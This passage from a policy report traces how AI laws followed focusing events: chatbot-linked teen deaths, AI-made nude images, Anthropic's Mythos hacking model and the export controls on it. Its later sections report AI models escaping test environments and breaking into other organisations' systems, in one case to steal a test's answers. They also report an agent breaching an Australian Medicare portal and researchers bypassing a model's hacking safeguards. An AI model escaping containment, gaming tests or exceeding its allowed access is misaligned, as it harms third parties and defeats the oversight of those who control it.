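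The New York law applies to systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, a guide for companies, operators must remind users at the start of a session and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. They must also detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

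In California, Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025 and cited the Florida death as evidence of the danger. The bill's central requirement is a plan for responding to users who mention suicide, which matches the case so closely that there is little doubt the case prompted the bill. The Assembly passed it 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, 355 days after the story.

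The bill became much weaker as it moved through the legislature. The March 2025 version required companies to stop their companion chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, or from giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. It also required regular outside audits and a count of how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. Later amendments removed all of these requirements. According to a later California Legislature analysis, the bill lost some supporters because it replaced audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games.

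The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), forbids companies to operate a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol against producing content about suicide or self-harm and publish the details. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say that it isn't one. For users it knows are minors, the company must provide a reminder every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual images. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

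On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this would amount to a total ban for minors. About two weeks later Character.AI, which was defending several lawsuits, went further than Newsom had been willing to and announced that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s.

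### The parents' testimony and the federal bills

Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Five days earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited their effects on children. The inquiry was a study and imposed no rules on the companies' products. In December, 42 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to 13 companies to demand safety tests, warning labels and independent audits (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

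Members of Congress proposed many bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one to make chatbots verify users' ages, and others wrote bills on disclosure, parental controls and chatbots that pose as doctors. House Republicans combined twelve bills on children's online safety into the KIDS Act, which passed the House by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the act would require parental controls for chatbots, games and messaging.

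Several senators thought the House bill was too weak because it lacked a "duty of care", a general legal duty to prevent harm to children. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, some of them covering chatbots. In October, legislators had still not agreed on a version. By mid-November, advocates hoped to attach some child-protection measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

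Two years after the Setzer story, Congress had passed no law on chatbots. It had paid attention and drafted bills, but chatbots had become part of an older dispute over social media, in which the parties disagreed about the duty of care and preemption. Policy windows often close because of competing proposals, which seem the best explanation here. The states were less divided. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, although most bills never pass.

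### Fake nudes in schools and the Take It Down Act

In the autumn of 2023, boys at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, used AI apps to turn ordinary photographs of girls into nude ones. One of the girls in Texas, 14-year-old Elliston Berry, could not get Snapchat to remove the pictures until the office of her senator, Ted Cruz, stepped in about nine months later. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one of them received tens of millions of views.

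Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House ran out of time. They reintroduced it in January 2025 with help from Melania Trump, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, 564 days after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the Westfield case.

The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement took effect a year after the signing. As of August 2026, the Act was the only enacted law in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of federal AI bills from the law firm Steptoe.

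Much of the Act built on existing law. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate photographs without consent, and in 2022 Congress had given victims the right to sue. The takedown procedure resembles the one that copyright owners use. AI had made a familiar abuse easy enough for a schoolboy to commit, so legislators could extend rules they already understood. The Act punishes people who publish an image, but not those who make one and keep it, and it places no duty on the company whose software generated the image.

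### Grok and three governments

In late December 2025, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's picture and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the result would appear under her post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and said five days later that it would block such edits of real people.

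Obscure apps had been able to do this for years. Grok was different because one of the world's largest social networks offered the service and displayed the results.

Britain could respond quickly because Parliament had already passed a law in June 2025 making it a crime to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create one. The government had not yet brought the offence into force, and did so in early February 2026, about five weeks after the scandal became international news. The communications regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation into X under existing law.

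Two scandals each opened a policy window in the US Senate but not in the House. On 13 January, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share sexual fakes of them. By mid-November 2026 the House had not taken it up, according to Mollenkamp. The Senate had passed the same proposal in July 2024, after the Taylor Swift images, but it died in the House.

The EU's response is the oddest of the three because it put its ban in a bill meant to lighten regulation. The bill, the Digital Omnibus, delayed parts of the AI Act. The Commission's draft of November 2025 did not mention sexual images, but legislators added the ban after the Grok scandal. Governments wanted the bill finished before August 2026, when the duties it postponed would otherwise have begun, so the ban had a deadline it would not have had as a separate bill. The ban came into force on 27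 July 2026 and has applied since 2 December.

The EU ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent, and AI-made sexual abuse material involving children. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that companies may not put an AI system on the market without adequate safeguards against such use, and that these might include detecting abuse. The ban therefore applies to general image generators as well as apps sold for making such material.

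### How long the laws took and whom they bind

The counts in this table start on the date each story became widely known: 23 October 2024 for the chatbot deaths, 2 November 2023 for the school images and 2 January 2026 for Grok.

| Law | Days to enactment | Days to application | Proposal before the event | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | 198 | 378 | None known | Operators of AI companions |
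| California SB 243 | 355 | 435 | No, but earlier social media laws offered models | Operators of companion chatbots |
| Take It Down Act | 564 | 564 for publishers, 929 for platforms | Partly, in state laws | People who publish images, and platforms |
| British offence of creating images | Already enacted | About 35 | Yes | People who create or request images |
| EU nudification ban | 206 (entry into force) | 334 | No, but a suitable bill was under way | Providers and users of AI systems |

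Britain took five weeks and the Take It Down Act took 564 days, which suggests that preparation matters a great deal. New York and the EU show that a bill that must pass for other reasons can partly make up for the lack of a ready-made proposal. The starting dates are debatable, though. SB 243 took 593 days if counted from Setzer's death instead of the news of it.

### Speech, age checks and enforcement

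Critics of SB 243 argued that it regulated speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the rule on suicide protocols depended on the content of a conversation and was too vague to survive in court. It also opposed the ban on unpredictable rewards, especially as it applied to adults. A court challenge was a serious risk because courts had already blocked two earlier California laws meant to protect children online. Legislators dropped the rewards provision but kept the protocol. Supporters could cite the Florida judge in Garcia's case, who was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

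Critics of the Take It Down Act had a different complaint. Platforms have 48 hours to judge a request and face no penalty for removing too much, so they may delete lawful material because of a false report. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make sharing these images a crime, objected to the takedown provision. The sponsors replied that within days an image can spread too widely to remove, and that anyone requesting removal must sign a good-faith statement. The signed statement does little to deter someone willing to lie, but a slower procedure would not have helped girls like Berry soon enough.

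Age checks are the hardest of these problems because nobody has found a rule that protects all children without checking the ages of adults. The KIDS Act does not explicitly require age checks, but Joe Mullin of the EFF argues that companies afraid of liability will demand driving licences or face scans from everyone. Ambrose, whose think tank generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, calls age verification ineffective and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. California avoided requiring age checks by protecting only users whom a company knows to be minors. This spares adults from showing identification but gives companies a reason not to ask users their age.

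Enforcement is uneven as well. Someone suing under SB 243 must show that a violation injured them, which raises the same problem of causation as the lawsuits over the deaths. Operators of nudification apps can hide abroad, and people can run image models on their own computers, out of regulators' sight. But X changed Grok within about two weeks once several governments had threatened to act. Such rules work best on large companies, which also reach the most people.

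### What the laws leave alone

None of these laws limits how capable a model may become or requires its developer to test whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The EU ban comes closest to regulating development, since a company may have to build safeguards into its image generator, but those safeguards concern one kind of output. SB 243 applies to whoever offers a companion chatbot to the public, even if another company trained the underlying model. Separate deaths of individual teenagers do not meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries in SB 53, California's law on frontier models.

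These laws were easier to pass and defend because they were narrow. Showing a reminder every three hours is a small burden for a company, and no politician wants to speak up for fake nudes of schoolgirls. After Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, his adviser David Sacks said the administration would not target state laws that promoted children's safety online, but laws on frontier models got no such assurance.

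Some parents did ask for a broader law. That same month, the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) published a letter in which parents urged Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, which she did. Harm to children can therefore add support for such a law, although the legislature had passed this one before the parents wrote.

Lawsuits may cover more than the new statutes do. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe and its collection of children's data. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints also describe autonomous agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and Iowa's includes a separate count on how OpenAI tested them.

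## Claude Mythos, April 2026: a dangerous capability shown before it did harm

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it thought too dangerous to release to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

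Defenders can repair such flaws once they know about them, but criminals can use them to break in. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to selected organisations, hoping they could fix important software before other developers built similar models. Anthropic had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

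The announcement was a capability demonstration, and it also fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it revealed possible future harm. As with recombinant DNA, the technology's developers warned of the danger themselves. But unlike the biologists of 1974, Anthropic kept using its model and shared it with partners.

### The White House changes its tone

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. A memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), dates the meeting to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. They could act quickly partly because Anthropic had already been discussing Mythos with officials. Many of the bankers were also already in Washington for an industry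 meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

The Trump administration had until then opposed most AI regulation, and it was in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump had revoked Biden's requirement that developers report their safety tests, but he had not ended federal testing. The renamed testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

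On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that the government might require future models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before companies released them. American drug companies have needed that kind of approval since 1962.

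Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, retreated from the idea the same day. She wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and that innovators, not bureaucracy, should lead. Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, inferred that drug-style approval was unlikely. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser until March, also responded to Hassett. According to Tech Policy Press, he argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

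Mythos was not the only reason for the change of tone. One official plan would have had the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI systems used by federal, state and local governments. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, an Axios report, cites a source who said work on the plan had begun before Mythos. Officials were also worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks before the November elections. Mythos seems to have accelerated work already under way.

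### The order of 2 June

Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing. The draft, which Gizmodo published in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also stated that nothing in the section on this access authorised a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

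Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all phoned him to object. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that the signing was called off because several of the invited executives could not come.

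Twelve days later Trump signed almost the same text in private. BGR, a lobbying firm, compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The government would get up to 30 days of access instead of 90, and agencies would also have to consult the Commerce Secretary. Some companies had wanted 14 days. Trump probably wouldn't have signed the order with so few changes if he had objected strongly to the framework itself, so the lobbying seems to have shortened the government's maximum access by 60 days and changed little else.

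Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), credits Sacks with securing the voluntary framework and says he pushed for the clause against licensing. Both were already in the May draft, so the cancelled signing did not produce them. He may have won them earlier or defended them against officials who wanted compulsory testing.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers then choose whether to share them. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It imposes no duty on developers.

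The public, including some of Trump's own supporters, wanted more regulation than the order imposed. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had asked him to require testing and approval before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its poll is not neutral, but Kahn notes that other polls also found most Republicans fearful about AI's effects.

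Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which promotes AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The new memorandum also told agencies to make sure that no company could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially alter an AI system that American forces rely on. Agency heads were to end agreements with companies that showed a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The drafters probably had Anthropic in mind, given its dispute with the Pentagon.

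### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards to block dangerous requests, including those for help with hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that in less than three months the company had gone from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version.

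The first compulsory measure came three days later. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

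Lutnick's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. News reports give rougher, conflicting figures for the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts it at two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* puts it at roughly three.

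In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The trigger was a report from Amazon, an Anthropic partner. Its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one.

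Anthropic said the finding was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic was right, the Amazon report was barely a near miss. Before April, few senior officials thought of a chatbot as a possible weapon, and Lutnick's department would probably not have reacted so strongly to a report like this.

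The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Members of Congress asked whether the department had followed required procedures, and an official later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the controls and that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026).

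The controls cut off allied governments that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, much as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off Britain. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out the irony that Trump's government made an American supplier cut off allied governments a week after his memorandum said that no supplier should be able to switch off AI that American forces rely on.

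### The Great American AI Act

Congress was also working on legislation. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, before formally introducing it. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trahan wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her. Her support is some of the better evidence that the demonstration changed a legislator's position, although she may have had other reasons that she didn't mention.

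The draft's rules on safety plans and incident reports came largely from California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Unlike those laws, it would create a federal licence for auditors, who would check the largest developers every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. State legislators had in effect prepared much of the proposal before Mythos appeared.

In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still enforce laws on how people use or sell AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares this with the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. The new clause was much narrower, but it would almost certainly have overridden the three state laws on frontier models.

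It is harder to say whether the draft would have overridden other state laws, because many cover both development and use. A rule on how companies offer chatbots to children would probably survive, but one requiring changes to a chatbot's training might not. Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy", thought the draft was the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but that it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place.

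### Whether licensing had begun

By the end of June the administration and members of Congress had responded to Mythos in several ways, with very different legal force.

| Response | Days after 7 April | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with three more companies | 28 | Voluntary |
| Executive order | 56 | Binds agencies, voluntary for developers |
| Great American AI Act | 58 | None, as a draft |
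| Security memorandum | 59 | Binds agencies, and reaches suppliers through contracts |
| Export controls on Anthropic | 66 | Binding on one company, withdrawn after 18 days |

CSIS concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that worries about Mythos had "done very little to change the overall approach of the administration". The main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. CSIS also saw the delay and the shorter access period as signs of how much influence technology executives had in the White House.

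Bullock and many other commentators thought the export controls had created a "de facto licensing regime", since Anthropic could not offer its best models until an official agreed. By 22 May the White House had reportedly already stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, which Kahn called a kind of ad hoc licensing. On 26 June another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and described this as a short-term step.

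CSIS was right about the order of 2 June, which is what it was assessing, but its conclusion is much harder to reconcile with the controls of 12 June. The administration had promised not to require permission for new models, and ten days later it made one company get permission. A licensing system, however, normally has published criteria that apply to everybody, while these controls had no published criteria and applied to only one company. The government had examined the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 much less closely, though that model was almost as good at hacking as Mythos. Companies learned that officials might stop a release, but they could not tell what would prompt officials to do it.

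On the scale of five outcomes, Mythos drew attention, prompted proposals and executive measures, and contributed to one binding order that did not last. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, as Sacks had feared.

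### Whether Anthropic was advertising

Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them sound impressive or to get rules that suit them. After the June controls, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the "ridiculous fear mongering" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", though he also objected to the government's action.

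Anthropic benefited from the announcement. The Pentagon was trying to drop the company as a supplier, but within weeks the chief of staff and other senior officials were meeting Amodei, and the White House was looking for ways to let agencies use Mythos despite its own ban on Anthropic's products. Trump said the company was "shaping up". Anthropic gave the partners up to $100 million of free use but planned to charge them afterwards. It also supported the executive order, and on 10 June Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one.

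Even so, the evidence suggests that the danger was real. The developers of OpenBSD and the video program repaired the flaws that Anthropic described, so outsiders could check those claims. According to Kahn, tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute both found GPT-5.5 nearly as capable as Mythos, which makes it hard to dismiss the ability as one company's publicity. The April announcement would also have been expensive advertising. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for two months and then lost 18 days of sales from that model's successor, partly because officials had taken its warnings seriously.

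The suspicion about rules is harder to dismiss, but it applies to both sides. Musk and Zuckerberg, who lobbied against the order, also ran companies that develop AI models. Officials would depend less on what these companies told them if they could measure dangerous capabilities themselves. The classified tests in the June order were meant to let them do so, but a developer could still refuse to hand over its model.

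## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models and the push for federal law

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and they broke in to steal the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. One of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been on general release since 9 July.

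The break-in was both a harm incident, although it did little damage, and a capability demonstration, because the models worked out and carried out the attack without human help. Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot", which in debates about AI means a limited event that makes a larger danger believable. According to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), some experts had expected governments to act only after "a Three Mile Island for AI".

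As with DeepSeek, people drew opposite lessons from the same facts. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, thought governments were more likely to restrict open models that are good at hacking. Jake Williams, a security researcher, suspected an ordinary failure of control at OpenAI's test laboratory. If he was right, the incident was less impressive as a demonstration of capability but made a stronger case for outside checks on laboratories.

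### The two bills of 23 July

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to keep the ability to shut those models down, and after a serious incident the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If it didn't, it could be fined up to $20 million a day. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also had a shutdown requirement.

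The sponsors cited the break-in, but their bill would probably not have covered it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a test when the models got out. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* pointed out that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company would have a good defence. The exemption is sensible for most tests, since companies provoke bad behaviour on purpose and should not have to report it every time they succeed.

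The mismatch arose because the sponsors wrote the bill before the attack was public. The copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first reported the attack. The sponsors had therefore written the bill for other reasons and attached it to the break-in when the news came, much as Kingdon says policy entrepreneurs do. One of those reasons was probably the June export controls on Anthropic. In an op-ed, Lieu called the controls "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and complained that officials had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would give them several options in between, starting with slowing a model down.

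That may not reassure other countries. Foreign governments were already wary of Washington's control over models they depend on, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked US diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

The second bill was the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal from Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other members of Congress. Its main provisions had been public for seven weeks in their draft Great American AI Act of 4 June. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the duties increase with the size of the developer and include risk plans, independent audits and incident reports. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill would probably have required OpenAI to report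 the break-in, because it counted losing control of a model as a reportable incident even if no harm resulted.

Since June, the sponsors had cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, and given the Commerce Secretary a new power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The break-in might explain the shorter deadline, which is a quick edit. It is a poor explanation for the emergency power, because the sponsors would have had to write the provisions for hearings, time limits and criminal penalties within a week of Hugging Face's report. The export controls had already given them a reason to write it in June.

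Other proposals were older too. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner had proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency. Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting in June. Roll Call had already described the Great American AI Act as joining "the growing ranks" of AI frameworks in Congress. The break-in gave lawmakers an occasion to promote proposals they already had, but there is little sign that it produced new ones in July.

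### More incidents and the Medicare breach

Disclosures by other companies suggested that the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI. Meta disclosed an incident by early August. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. This series of incidents fits O'Donovan's suggestion that experience of a problem has to accumulate before a policy window opens. The disclosures don't prove that such incidents were becoming more common, because companies may have started looking for them, or admitting to them, only after July.

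One of the worst had happened earlier, in June, when an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government was planning a crackdown on AI. The article appeared five months after the breach, but only about two months after the government learned of it.

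The Medicare breach is a better argument for compulsory incident reporting than the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face noticed the attack and told the public. But the FRONTIER Act would not have solved Australia's problem, because it would have required OpenAI to tell the US Commerce Department but not the foreign government whose system the agent had entered. AI has no equivalent of the convention on nuclear accidents that governments adopted after Chernobyl.

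### The alarm of September

In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Their warnings seem to have moved Congress more than the August incidents had, although they described no new accident. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists several efforts by members of both parties that began or revived within a week. For example, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their 2025 bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. They wrote that attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

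Company leaders were also asking for government action. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that their increasingly urgent warnings met "political intransigence in Washington". Some of them publicly supported slowing development. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The chatbot subscribers who filed the lawsuit on 18 September cited the leaders' statements as evidence of an illegal agreement, which gave some support to Amodei's concern.

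Campaign groups wanted more than talks between companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The coalition cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that let states set stricter rules. The last demand conflicted with the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois on transparency, audits and incident reports.

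Congress did not act, most immediately because the people who controlled its timetable did not want to. On 13 September Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran until after the November elections. The next day President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

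Supporters' second problem was that they had too many bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce another within a week. Competition among the bills probably mattered less than the Speaker's opposition, because even a single agreed bill would have needed his permission to reach a vote.

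Solender argues that the parties cooperate most often during crises, and gives examples from the 2021–2023 Congress, which followed the Capitol riot and the start of the pandemic. His most convincing example is a 2022 gun law, which Congress passed about a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. His other examples, on infrastructure and semiconductors, had much less to do with the crises that preceded them. Unlike the Uvalde shooting, the events of 2026 had killed nobody, so legislators who wanted to wait did not have to face victims' families.

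### The White House accord and its task force

On 29 September, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an agreement about it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's companies also signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

Under the accord, companies that train the most advanced models should do four things:

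- monitor their models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
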